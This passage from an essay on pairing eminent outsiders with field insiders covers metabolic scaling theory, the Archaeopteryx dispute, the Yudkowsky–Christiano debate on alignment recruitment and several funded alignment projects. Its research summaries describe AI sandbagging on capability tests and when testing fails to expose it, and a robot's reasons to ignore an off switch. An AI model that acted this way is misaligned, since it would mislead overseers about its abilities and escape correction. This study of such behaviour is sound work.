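Brown was also an unusual ecologist. Frustrated with experiments on small plots of land over a few seasons, he and a colleague had coined the name "macroecology" for the study of patterns across whole continents. Like West, he was willing to ignore detail to see a general pattern, which many biologists were not. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2018), West describes a talk after which a listener told him he had explained a great deal, then asked what he could tell a person who worked on crayfish. If West had been paired with that listener instead of Brown, their Friday meetings might have ended much sooner.

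Brown had already criticised his field's standard methods, so he was unlikely to press a newcomer to conform. But a partner who shares a newcomer's taste for simplification may not notice when the two of them have simplified too much.

### From branching vessels to the power 3/4

In *A General Model for the Origin of Allometric Scaling Laws in Biology*, West, Brown and Enquist (1997) treat the circulation as a set of pipes. One large vessel leaves the heart and splits into *n* smaller ones, each of which splits into *n* more, and so on down to the capillaries, which supply the cells. Three assumptions determine the shape of the network.

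First, the branches after a split have the same total cross-sectional area as the vessel before it, which lets blood flow with little wasted energy. Area depends on the square of the radius, so each of the *n* branches has a radius *n*^(−1/2) times the radius of the original vessel.

Second, the network fills the body. Each vessel serves a region of tissue whose volume is proportional to the cube of the vessel's length, and the *n* branches together must serve the same region as their parent. Each branch is therefore *n*^(−1/3) times as long as its parent.

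Third, capillaries are the same size in every animal. A larger animal has more of them and needs more levels of branching to reach them.

If *n* is 8, for example, every branch is half as long as its parent and has about 0.35 times its radius. A large animal with one more level of branching than another large animal has eight times as many capillaries. Its total cross-sectional area is also eight times as large, because total area is the same at every level from the heart to the capillaries. The route from heart to capillary is about twice as long, because the extra vessel is twice as long as the longest one in the smaller animal. The network therefore holds about 8 × 2 = 16 times as much blood.

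In general, if *N* is the number of capillaries, the total cross-section grows as *N* and the length of the route as *N*^(1/3), so

blood volume ∝ *N* × *N*^(1/3) = *N*^(4/3)

If blood makes up the same share of every animal's body, mass *M* also grows as *N*^(4/3), so *N* grows as *M*^(3/4). If every capillary also delivers blood at the same rate, metabolic rate grows as *M*^(3/4) too. This matches the example, in which an animal 16 times as heavy needs only 8 times as much energy, since 16^(3/4) is 8.

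By the same rules, the radius of the largest vessel should grow as *N*^(1/2), or mass to the power 3/8, and its length as *N*^(1/3), or mass to the power 1/4. Whitfield reports that measurements of the aorta in different species match these predictions. This agreement is better evidence for the theory than the 3/4 exponent, which all three men had set out to derive.

### Which field each assumption came from

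West was to handle the mathematics and physics, and Brown and Enquist were to tell him whether the models made biological sense. The rule for cross-sections came from the physics of fluids. Before he met the others, West had also settled on fractals, shapes that repeat the same branching pattern at smaller and smaller scales.

Capillaries are about the same size in an elephant as in a mouse, a biological fact that Gell-Mann connected with the size of cells. Brown and Enquist seem the likely source of the idea of a fixed capillary size, since West had admitted that he knew too little about blood vessels, but none of the accounts names the person who proposed it.

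Either the physicist or the ecologists could have proposed the assumption that the network wastes as little energy as possible. Physicists often look for the arrangement that minimises energy. Ecologists do something similar when they calculate, for example, the mixture of land plants and pondweed that would give a moose the most energy and enough sodium. Ecologists also know the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's objection that evolution need not make any organ as good as it could be. The ecologists had also thought of networks independently of West.

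The origin of a later addition to the theory, an adjustment for temperature, is clearer. Jamie Gillooly, a biologist who had studied how size and temperature affect plankton, joined the group after meeting Brown in 1999. He knew that temperature mattered, and West, the physicist, suggested accounting for it with the Boltzmann factor, a standard expression in physics for the chance that two colliding molecules will react. Among organisms of the same size, the fastest metabolic rate is about 200 times the slowest. Adjusting for temperature reduced the difference to about 20 times.

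Brown and Enquist gave West, to varying degrees, all four kinds of help that an insider can offer: knowledge of earlier work, judgement about ideas, skills or data, and standing in the field. But nearly everything known about who did what comes from the participants, looking back on a success. Whitfield's book isn't fully independent either, since he thanks Brown and Enquist for correcting a draft. The division of labour was probably messier than these accounts suggest.

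### What critics made of the theory

*Science* sent the paper to eight reviewers, about twice the usual number. Three thought it outstanding, three thought it good and two thought it remarkably stupid. Having two ecologists as coauthors didn't win over every reviewer, though a paper by West alone might have fared worse.

In 2004 the biologists Jan Kozłowski and Marek Konarzewski called the model "mathematically incorrect" and "biologically unjustified". Brown, West and Enquist replied that the critics had misread the paper, misrepresented the model and made serious mistakes. West and Brown also answered criticisms in *The origin of allometric scaling laws in biology from genomes to ecosystems* (2005), which applied the theory to plants, growth and the rate of genetic change.

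Even the short derivation shows why people might argue about the mathematics. If a vessel serves a volume proportional to the cube of its length, and capillaries have a fixed length, each capillary would seem to serve a fixed amount of tissue. An animal twice as heavy would then need twice as many capillaries, which gives a power of 1. The theory avoids this because each capillary in a larger animal supplies more cells, and each cell uses energy more slowly. A whale has about a million times as many capillaries as a shrew but 100 million times the body mass, so each capillary must serve about 100 times as much tissue, in a region roughly 4.6 times as wide. The theory is consistent if a vessel of a given length serves more tissue in a larger animal, but the rule for lengths doesn't explain why it should.

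About ten years after the paper, other researchers found a more damaging problem. They calculated that the model gives exactly 3/4 only for infinitely large animals. Friction dominates the flow in the smallest vessels, so in the full model their radii shrink more slowly, by *n*^(−1/3) at each level. As a result, every level of these small vessels holds the same amount of blood. In a small animal, where such vessels make up most of the network, blood volume grows almost in proportion to the number of capillaries, so the power should be closer to 1 and fall towards 3/4 as animals get larger.

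Mammals seem to do the opposite. In 2010 researchers who analysed measurements from many species reported that the power rises with body mass, so the data follow a gentle curve on a logarithmic plot instead of the straight line that a single power would give. The original model does not fit these data, but the researchers suggested changes that might make it fit, so the basic idea of a supply network may survive.

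Deriving the 3/4 exponent also doesn't show that the model's assumptions are right. The physicist Jayanth Banavar thought the model needlessly complicated. He, two other physicists and the biologist John Damuth derived the same exponent from a network without fractals or the physics of fluid flow. West and his partners replied that their model predicts more details of real animals.

Brown and Enquist could tell West when the vessels in his model didn't resemble those in a real animal. That was valuable, but they could still miss errors in the theory. The curve in the mammal data is too slight to notice from general knowledge of animals, and finding it took a statistical analysis that nobody on the team had done.

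### Two astronomers and a fossil

A dispute over a fossil shows how badly outsiders can go wrong when they challenge specialists. This dispute and the story of West and Brown are hand-picked examples, so they illustrate how an insider's knowledge can matter but don't show how often newcomers succeed with an insider or fail without one.

*Archaeopteryx* was a feathered animal with teeth and a long bony tail that lived about 150 million years ago. Its fossils are famous evidence that birds evolved from reptiles. In 1985 the astronomers Fred Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe, with several co-authors, claimed that the specimen in London's Natural History Museum was a forgery. They argued that someone had spread a paste of crushed limestone around a genuine reptile skeleton and pressed modern feathers into the paste.

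Alan Charig and other scientists at the museum answered in *Science* in 1986. The fossil lies between two slabs of rock that once fitted together. In the feathered areas, hairline cracks and small branching mineral growths called dendrites match exactly across the two slabs. A layer of paste on the surface would have covered them.

Someone who knew how limestone cracks and how minerals grow in it could have suggested this check in an afternoon, so the astronomers needed advice more than a partner. They might not have taken the advice, since they went on to defend the charge in a book.

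It is also doubtful that they failed because they had no palaeontologist. A palaeontologist who saw the matching cracks in the slabs would have had no reason to join the project. Since insiders choose which projects to join, a refusal may mean the idea is bad. If the chemist's colleague declines to work with her, the director should therefore ask him why. An objection she can check, as anyone could check the cracks in the limestone, deserves more weight than his general opinion that outsiders don't understand the field.

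## The dispute over recruiting eminent scientists to alignment

Alignment researchers disagree about whether eminent outsiders can help and whether anyone in the field is fit to guide them. A specialist guiding a chemist who has moved into alignment may have no objection that the chemist can check. The chemist could look for matching cracks in the two slabs of limestone, as anyone could, but nobody can yet test whether a method of controlling AI will work on systems far more capable than people.

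### Yudkowsky's case against paying for eminence

The best-known argument against recruiting such people is in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote it in 2022 after 21 years of work on the problem. He argues that a funder can't pay geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work.

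Yudkowsky says that eminent scientists tend to come from fields where people quickly find out which results are good, and that they may not do equally great work without that feedback. A chemist can test a catalyst in the morning and know by evening whether it worked. In alignment, he argues, the test that matters comes when a system first becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, and nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. This worry applies less to some eminent scientists, such as particle physicists, who may wait a decade for a decisive experiment.

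Yudkowsky offers no data for this premise. Hill and colleagues' estimates do suggest that eminence in one field carries over poorly to another, because experienced scientists did no better than beginners when both moved far from their earlier work. But most of those scientists presumably moved to fields with reasonable feedback, so a lack of feedback is unlikely to explain the result.

He adds that these people chose fields where others would easily see their talent, which may not be where humanity most needed it, and that the ability alignment requires is rare anyway. He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading are more likely than a random person to make core contributions, especially if they are still in their twenties. In the better-prepared world he imagines near the end of the list, half the people who would have gone into string theory work on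 alignment instead and make real progress. He therefore objects to treating success in another field as a qualification, not to recruiting outsiders.

His remaining premises are that eminent recruits probably don't know where the real difficulties lie and can't tell good alignment work from bad. He thinks funders can't tell either, unless he evaluates everything himself, which he says he lacks the stamina to do.

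The argument rests mostly on this claim about judgement. Suppose each recruit costs $5 million and one in fifty makes a core contribution. That contribution costs $250 million, which is cheap if the danger is anything like what Yudkowsky describes. Most entries to InnoCentive's contests failed too, but the contests still worked because the firms could tell which entries deserved the prize. A funder who can't recognize the core contribution would have paid for fifty reports without knowing which to use.

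Yudkowsky is slightly more hopeful about promising large prizes to anyone who produces good work. The funder then doesn't have to predict who will succeed, but somebody still has to judge whether the work is good. That may be easier after a few years, when other researchers have tried to build on it. A prize also doesn't give a chemist new to alignment anyone to work with in the meantime.

### The professors who were not persuaded

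MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced a public Q&A on LessWrong, an online forum, with Yudkowsky and several researchers who had been debating him. One questioner asked about hiring Terence Tao, a leading mathematician. Yudkowsky replied that they would certainly pay Tao if he wanted to work on alignment, but that advisers always told him money can't get people of that calibre to work on something that doesn't interest them. He added that "we" had "extensively verified" that offering money doesn't particularly work for university professors.

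He is well placed to know, but his reply contains nothing that anyone could check. He doesn't say how many professors he had in mind, what they were offered or what happened next. They may have turned the money down, or accepted it and produced little. The first seems more likely, because the question was about getting people interested. If so, the experience shows that such people are hard to recruit, but not how good their alignment research would be. Professors who refused one small institute with an unusual research programme might still accept an offer from someone else. If they did accept the money, the director would want to know whether they worked alone.

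### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published a reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, in June 2022. Both men wrote before ChatGPT's release, so the exchange may not reflect their current views.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects miss the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards the most tractable problems. He says that scientists in other fields often choose problems that are tractable or only just out of reach, whereas people took up alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure that it can be solved. This difference matters for eminent recruits, whose records may owe a lot to their skill in choosing soluble problems.

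They disagree about how much feedback alignment researchers can get. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, but thinks they can learn from experiments before then. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures to study. They also have theoretical questions they can't answer, and current methods of interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI system) don't meet the standards they have set. A recruit could work on any of these problems and find out if she was wrong.

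He also believes that checking an idea is much easier than producing one in almost every field. He was writing about research proposed by AI systems, but if the point holds for people, a colleague who could never have had the chemist's idea may still be able to judge it.

The two men disagree less on the largest questions. Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't expose researchers' mistakes in time. Answering the highest-level questions will therefore depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

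He does not think Yudkowsky has special expertise in how research progresses. He cites two of Yudkowsky's predictions that he considers wrong: that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. These examples are a reason not to rely on Yudkowsky's word alone for his generalisations about which scientists will fail. But they are only two examples, chosen by an opponent, and don't show whose judgement of alignment is better.

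Christiano's most useful point for a recruiter is that society has spent very little effort on alignment. He thinks MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most problems that established fields routinely solve, so its failure to solve alignment is weak evidence of what others could do.

### Whether a researcher must find the problem unaided

Yudkowsky also doubts people who needed persuading. He says in *AGI Ruin* that he noticed the dangers unprompted and finds it hard to expect real alignment work from someone who waited for a persuasive argument. He describes a core researcher as someone who could have written his list from scratch. Nearly every senior recruit would fail this test, because recruiting people means persuading them.

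A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment objected that no other research field expects people to have found its problems on their own. Nobody thinks that only people who discovered climate change for themselves can help to limit it. The physicist Geoffrey West made progress on a puzzle about metabolic rate that biologists had found long before him.

Spotting a danger unaided is a poor sign of ability, though Yudkowsky could answer that he is looking for such signs even if other fields don't need them. Whether a person spots the danger depends too much on what she happened to be reading and how busy she was. A chemist who has never considered the question hasn't tried and failed to see it.

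Christiano rejects the test for a different reason. He regards Yudkowsky's list as mainly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize, and says more careful arguments exist elsewhere. His example is ARC's report on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. By his count, the report describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones on the list, and about half of those ten are also on the list.

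### Whether alignment has insiders to rely on

That partial overlap matters for pairing because a colleague who learned the field from one of these documents may not warn the chemist about difficulties found only in the other.

In Yudkowsky's account, optimistic newcomers to a field normally attack a hard problem, find that their theories are wrong and become "cynical old veterans" who can warn the next group. He argues that alignment can't produce such veterans if its first major failure kills everyone. The colleague's ten years in the field would then lack the failures that usually make experience valuable. On Christiano's view, the colleague could be a veteran of some parts of the problem. He may have watched several interpretability methods fail and know why, without knowing whether a successful one would be enough to make a powerful system safe.

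The question session, published as a discussion of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, shows how little the insiders agreed on. One participant listed basic questions that divided the field, such as how hard alignment is, what the main obstacles are, and whether the work is more like writing a secure operating system that works the first time or like the engineering of the Manhattan Project. A researcher who had debated Yudkowsky said that accepting Yudkowsky's view would completely change their work, because it implied that their current work was useless.

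They also disagreed about how to judge a plan. Matthew Gray argued that people are too optimistic because they combine attractive features without noticing that these conflict. His example was cultured meat, where larger tanks help meet some targets and smaller tanks help meet others, yet forecasters assume progress on all of them at once. Rohin Shah replied with OpenAI Five, an AI system that learned to play the video game Dota. Playing the game seemed to require many abilities, including planning and teamwork, and people thought it very unlikely that one method would produce them all, but a fairly standard training method did. If the chemist's plan needs five things to go right, one of these insiders might tell her that they conflict, and the other that they could well happen together.

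Some people think alignment researchers can recognise promise in newcomers to their field. In an online debate about hiring Tao, one commenter compared them to English professors, who can tell whether a great mathematician has any talent for writing. Another found it laughable that a field that had never aligned a general AI would judge Tao unsuitable. The comparison with English professors is weak because they largely agree on many examples of good writing, whereas alignment researchers have no finished solution to compare new work with.

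Their judgement already affects who gets money. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in the same discussion that people with promising new ideas were rare, and that it would be crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas had a shred of hope. But MIRI would decide which ideas met that standard. A commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* complained that some of the field's first thinkers "call everyone else fakers", though the commenter later described this as a personal impression. If the complaint is even partly right, an insider may dismiss the chemist's idea because it resembles the work of a school the insider already rejects.

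### What each position implies for pairing

If recruits mainly need to learn where the difficulties lie, an insider can teach them. One participant in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* discussion suggested that most people who could get into a doctoral programme in machine learning were worth funding if they were motivated, worked full-time and had a good mentor. Mentors had ideas that newcomers could develop without inventing a whole approach, but newcomers had to talk to them often because the approaches were mostly unwritten. The participant hoped that people could learn the approaches from written material within a few years.

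This is evidence of what one insider believed, and it supports regular advice at least as much as joint research. The same participant said that mentors were scarce and spent their time with the strongest newcomers. Those newcomers would probably do better than the rest even if mentoring had no effect. The time the colleague spends with the chemist is also time he can't give to junior researchers, who may need it more.

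If Yudkowsky is right, pairing a newcomer with an ordinary insider won't solve the problem. He thinks the field can't recognise real progress, and says he doesn't know how to teach others to notice the difficulties. A colleague who shares his views could tell the chemist which plans fail for known reasons, but by Yudkowsky's standard this wouldn't make her a core researcher. A director who accepts his argument should question whether to recruit her at all, whoever her partner is.

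If insiders disagree because nobody knows who is right, it matters more which insider a recruit is paired with. Suppose five recruits separately arrive with the same good idea, and each one's partner has a 40% chance of talking the recruit out of it. If the partners judge independently, the chance that all five recruits drop the idea is only about 1% (0.4⁵). If the partners belong to one school and always make the same judgement, the chance is 40%. A laboratory with several recruits should therefore choose partners from different schools, even if its director thinks one school is more likely to be right.

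If there is only one recruit, the director can ask a second insider, from a rival school, to read the chemist's plan before she starts. An objection that both insiders raise for the same reason deserves more weight than one that follows from a single school's assumptions. The review takes a few hours and doesn't require the rivals to work together.

### Specified problems and open ones

Some parts of alignment resemble the contests in which outsiders succeeded alone. One difficulty in ARC's report, as Christiano summarises it, is that an AI system trained on people's judgements may learn to predict what a person would say instead of reporting what it knows. If the chemist proposes a way to train honest systems, she can ask whether a system that only predicted human answers would score as well. If it would, her proposal fails, and she has learned this in an afternoon. Passing this test doesn't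 show that the method works, because it may fail in another way, but she can improve her proposal many times without using her colleague's time.

Alignment as a whole has no precise problem statement to give outsiders. One questioner in the discussion suggested that part of it was a mathematical problem, if people knew how to phrase it precisely. Someone replied by asking how anyone would state a theorem that an AI system would put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. They joked that anyone who could state it would have done "250% of the work" of aligning the system. Insiders wrote the problem statements for InnoCentive's entrants, but on this view no insider in alignment could write one for the main problem.

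The chemist therefore needs a partner most on open questions, where the partner's judgement is also hardest to check. Even on a specified problem, he can misdirect her. Yudkowsky and Christiano both think researchers favour problems on which they can make visible progress. She might completely solve the problem her partner gives her and find that the solution doesn't make any powerful system safer.

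Before she begins, the director could ask insiders from two schools what they would do differently if she succeeded. If neither can name anything, she should work on another problem. If only one can, the project may still be worthwhile, but its value depends on that school being right. She could then do the specified work largely alone and save long meetings with her colleague for when her results make her doubt the problem he set.

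## Senior scientists who have taken up alignment research

Several eminent scientists have already moved into alignment research, as the director plans for the chemist to do. Some worked closely with specialists in the field, and others had little more than occasional advice.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research by people from many disciplines. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and would average about £450,000 if the whole fund went to these 60 projects.

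The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invites applications from researchers who may never have considered alignment before. To help them, The Alignment Project organised its research agenda into questions for particular disciplines and suggested that readers go straight to their own. These questions resemble the problem statements that insiders wrote for InnoCentive's contests, but are much broader. The Alignment Project acknowledges that some topics get more detail mainly because its own teams and collaborators have worked on them. Many of the agenda's questions concern scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. A newcomer who follows the agenda closely may therefore end up working on problems those teams already favour, although the fund also accepts proposals on other subjects.

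Applicants list up to five pieces of earlier work relevant to the proposal, and the team must show it has the necessary expertise. An economist who studies incentives can meet this requirement without having written about AI. The chemist would find it harder, unless some of her methods already apply.

The UK AI Security Institute assigns each shortlisted applicant a "Research Sponsor" to help improve the proposal. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the sponsor spends about three weeks commenting on the aims, methods, risks and budget. A separate panel then judges the full application, because a sponsor who had helped with the application might argue for it. But sponsors also review the short first-stage applications, so newcomers get an insider's help only if insiders already liked their ideas.

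While working on the proposal, the sponsor and the applicants agree how often they will meet if it wins a grant, based on how much help the project needs. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* describes this support as ongoing academic mentorship, but the rules set no minimum number of meetings, so one recipient may talk to her sponsor every week and another hardly ever. Matching help to need is sensible, but it makes the value of a sponsor hard to measure, because the weakest projects may get the most meetings.

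A recipient whose sponsor only discusses ideas has to find her own research partner if she wants one. The grant can pay the salary of a researcher hired for the project, and collaborators can be independent consultants, so an economist could pay an alignment specialist to do part of the research. She couldn't spend the money on training, because the institute expects teams to already have the skills they need. The institute also asked for projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. A questioner at an information session complained that this left no time to recruit anyone, so in practice the partner has to be in place before the application goes in.

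The institute recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly, and six to 24 months for the others. West and Brown needed a couple of months of Friday meetings to understand each other. At that rate, a newcomer on one of the shorter grants might spend a third of it learning to understand her partner.

### What the first projects have produced

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris finished a preliminary paper with a third economist, Andrew Koh, in September 2026, less than seven months after the institute announced the grants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to set rules for an AI system whose goals and capabilities are unknown. In economics, mechanism design is the search for rules, such as those of an auction, under which people with private information will still behave as the designer wishes.

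One of their applications is sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. They assume that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. In their example, the best action is a number that depends on circumstances, and the designer's loss is the square of the error. If the right number is 3 and the system prefers a number 2 too high, it will choose 5 and the designer will lose 4. She doesn't know the size of this bias, but she can test the system first and use the results to decide which actions to permit.

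Whether testing helps depends on how a system's ability relates to its bias. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer will want to give them more freedom, so they gain nothing by pretending to be weak. Testing then lets her do as well as if she had known the system's abilities and bias from the start. If more capable systems are more biased, she will want to restrict them, which gives them a reason to pretend to be weaker. Testing is then useless, and the best she can do is permit the same actions whatever the results.

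This is a clear result on a subject that alignment researchers care about, and it uses the expertise that the economists brought with them. It is still some way from practical use. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylized and hope that experiments will follow. To apply the result, a company that tests its models would first need to know which of the two cases it is in.

The paper thanks Jacob Pfau, a member of the institute's alignment team, and several other people for helpful conversations. All three authors are economists, although Koh also has a post at Google DeepMind. The project therefore seems to have been advised by an alignment specialist rather than done in partnership with one. The acknowledgement doesn't show what Pfau contributed. He may have pointed the authors towards sandbagging, or he may have read a nearly finished draft and liked it.

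Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford made a smaller change of field, since he was already known for research on reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes his project as a mathematical model of how training can produce a system that poses a catastrophic risk. He and his colleague Ramesh Johari also belong to a second project, led by the statistician John Duchi, on the data AI systems would need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

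*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses a gap in earlier theory. Theorists often compare an AI system with the best possible one, which doesn't distinguish a disappointing system from a disastrous one. Others use the worst possible outcome, but that is what a malicious system would aim for, and the usual fear is of a system that does terrible damage while pursuing something else.

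Marklund and colleagues therefore use two other reference points. The first is the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. The second is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want, roughly a world without any of the improvements they have made. Suppose the first is 100 and the second is 0. A robot that breaks a vase might reduce the value to 99.99, which is bad but not catastrophic. A system that reduces it to 10 has removed nine-tenths of the difference between the two reference points.

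A good definition can be very useful to later researchers, but it takes years to find out whether they use it. The paper acknowledges the institute's funding and thanks the AI researcher Stuart Russell, among others, for comments, so here too the visible help is advice.

Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, works with Surya Ganguli, who has spent years applying physics to neural networks. They are testing a training method that Silverstein developed with another physicist. Its behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, so if it works on large models, researchers could better predict what kind of solution training will find. Ganguli's experience with neural networks doesn't make him a specialist in alignment, so the pair may get the method working without finding out whether predictable training makes a system any safer.

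The fund also supports people who already work on alignment, so its list of papers can't be used to measure what newcomers achieve. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for instance, received money from the fund and from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It studies a stage of training between a language model's general pretraining and its final tuning. The researchers used AI to find literature, suggest ideas and run experiments under their supervision. If this becomes common, it will be even harder to work out what a human partner added.

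At the end of each project, the institute uses a final report to check whether the researchers delivered what they had agreed to. This is a reasonable way to look after public money, but it does not measure the value of the research, because an economist can deliver the theorem she promised without anyone ever using it.

### The missing second round

In February 2026 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open that summer. The institute has since said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it will probably not run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there.

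Several of the institute's alignment researchers have left. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is returning to California for family reasons and will remain an adviser. He, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts have joined people from the research group Timaeus to found Resolution, a non-profit that plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Neither announcement connects the departures with the missing round.

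The departures show, though, that a specialist lent to a newcomer with a two-year grant may leave before the project ends. Before the colleague starts work with the chemist, the director should ask him how long he intends to stay.

### Daniel Murfet and singular learning theory

Daniel Murfet, another of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The group studies how neural networks learn, using singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory relies on algebraic geometry, in which Murfet was already an expert.

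A neural network has many adjustable parameters, and many different settings of them produce the same behaviour. Classical statistics assumes one best setting, with the error rising in every direction away from it. Singular learning theory drops this assumption. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the set of good settings shrinks as the allowed error decreases. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the volume of settings with an excess error below ε is proportional to ε^λ.

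If a model has a single parameter *w* and its error is *w*², the error is below ε over a range of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If its error is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε ten thousand times smaller makes the first range a hundred times narrower but the second only ten times narrower. The second solution is flatter and, under the theory, simpler.

For an ideal statistical learner with *n* examples, the theory predicts a preference for the solution with the smallest value of

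*nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the average error per example. Suppose one solution has a λ of 5, and another has a λ of 20 but makes an average error that is 0.02 lower. With 1,000 examples, the second solution saves 20 on the first term and costs about 104 more on the other, so the learner prefers the simpler one. With 10,000 examples it saves 200 and costs about 138 more, so the preference reverses. A learner may therefore change fairly suddenly from one way of doing a task to another. Alignment researchers would like to notice such a change if the new way was dangerous.

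Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They estimated the learning coefficient throughout training and used its changes to divide training into stages. The stages matched changes in what the model could do. For example, it first learned which words tend to follow one another, and later to continue patterns from earlier in the same text.

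This is decent evidence that the coefficient tracks something real in small models. But the theory describes an ideal learner, and companies train networks by a different procedure, so it may not fully apply to those networks. Resolution describes the research as having practical applications to models with a billion parameters, which is still far from preventing a much larger system from acquiring a harmful goal.

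Murfet's partners at Timaeus included Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, who had set up the group to work on alignment. The partnership may explain why he applied the theory to alignment and why he had people to test it on language models, though he might also have found such people at a university. It doesn't explain why he took up the theory, because he had released *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* with the statistician Susan Wei and others in 2020, about three years before Timaeus began.

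Resolution's founders cite their own collaboration as a reason to merge. Timaeus could work out when in training to intervene, and the institute could use its research on oversight to work out what behaviour to aim for. The founders also think such groups need to talk constantly, because exchanging ideas every six months would allow only about six exchanges if superintelligence arrived in three years. Their argument is plausible and fits the evidence that people in the same city more often think up research together. But they made it in an announcement intended to attract staff and money, and they don't say what either group would have achieved alone.

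Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. The founders don't plan to hire people who are so early in their careers that they need a lot of mentoring. They want research directors who will choose their own direction and staff. Murfet would suit such a post now, after several years in the field, but an eminent scientist in her first month in the field probably would not.

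### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson had a more limited task and finished much of it quickly. He is a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies how much computation different problems require. In 2022 he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, where he stayed for two years. In a public lecture that November, he described his main project up to then, a hidden signal that would show whether a language model had written a text.

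A language model writes by choosing one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each candidate a probability and then picks one at random. Aaronson's method replaces the random pick with one that only looks random. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. If the candidate's probability is *p*, the program chooses the one with the largest value of

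*r*^(1/*p*)

Suppose "river" has a probability of 0.75 and a number of 0.6, while "stream" has a probability of 0.25 and a number of 0.5. Their scores are 0.6^(1/0.75) ≈ 0.51 and 0.5^4 ≈ 0.06, so the program writes "river". It would have written "stream" only if that word's number had been above about 0.84. Over many choices, each word still appears in proportion to its probability, so a reader without the key notices nothing.

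Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers, which tend to be high for the chosen tokens because a high number made a token more likely to be chosen. The test adds up −ln(1 − *r*) over the text, where *r* is each chosen token's number. This averages 1 per token for ordinary writing and 1.5 for watermarked text if the model always has two equally likely choices. After 200 tokens the totals would be about 200 and 300, and chance would typically move the first by only about 14. Real text often leaves the model less choice, and where only one word is possible there is no signal. Aaronson thought a few hundred tokens would usually be enough.

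Aaronson credited Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, with building a working prototype. As with Hoff and Mazor's microprocessor, the idea needed someone who could make it work. Aaronson needed a partner inside the company to try it on OpenAI's own models. Joint work was therefore clearly necessary for the prototype, but less obviously so for the idea, which uses standard cryptographic tools that he already knew.

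OpenAI still had not released the watermark in August 2024, when the company said that people could get around it by having another model reword the text. Watermarking research also did not depend on Aaronson, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a different method in January 2023. A watermark mainly helps people catch cheating or propaganda, and does almost nothing to make an AI system pursue what its users intend.

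Aaronson made much less progress on that larger question. In a 2024 talk, he recalled regular calls with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever would be pleased to hear about the watermark, then ask for the mathematical definition of goodness, or of an AI system that loved humanity. Aaronson would promise to keep thinking about it. Sutskever knew as much about neural networks as almost anyone, but he could not turn this question into one that a complexity theorist could start work on.

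### Stuart Russell's own group

Stuart Russell was already one of the best-known researchers in AI, and co-author of its standard textbook, when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Hardly any professors worked on alignment at the time, so he had no established group of specialists to join. He worked with doctoral students and with Berkeley colleagues in robotics and machine learning, including Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel.

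One of the group's main ideas is that an AI system should be uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell used this idea to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits and the owner, who knows the action's value, stops it when it is harmful, the average is 6, so the robot does better to leave the off switch alone.

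The argument weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly a fifth of the time, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than acting. If she is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by ignoring her. A robot that is sure of what she wants also gains nothing by waiting, so the designer has to keep it uncertain for the right reasons.

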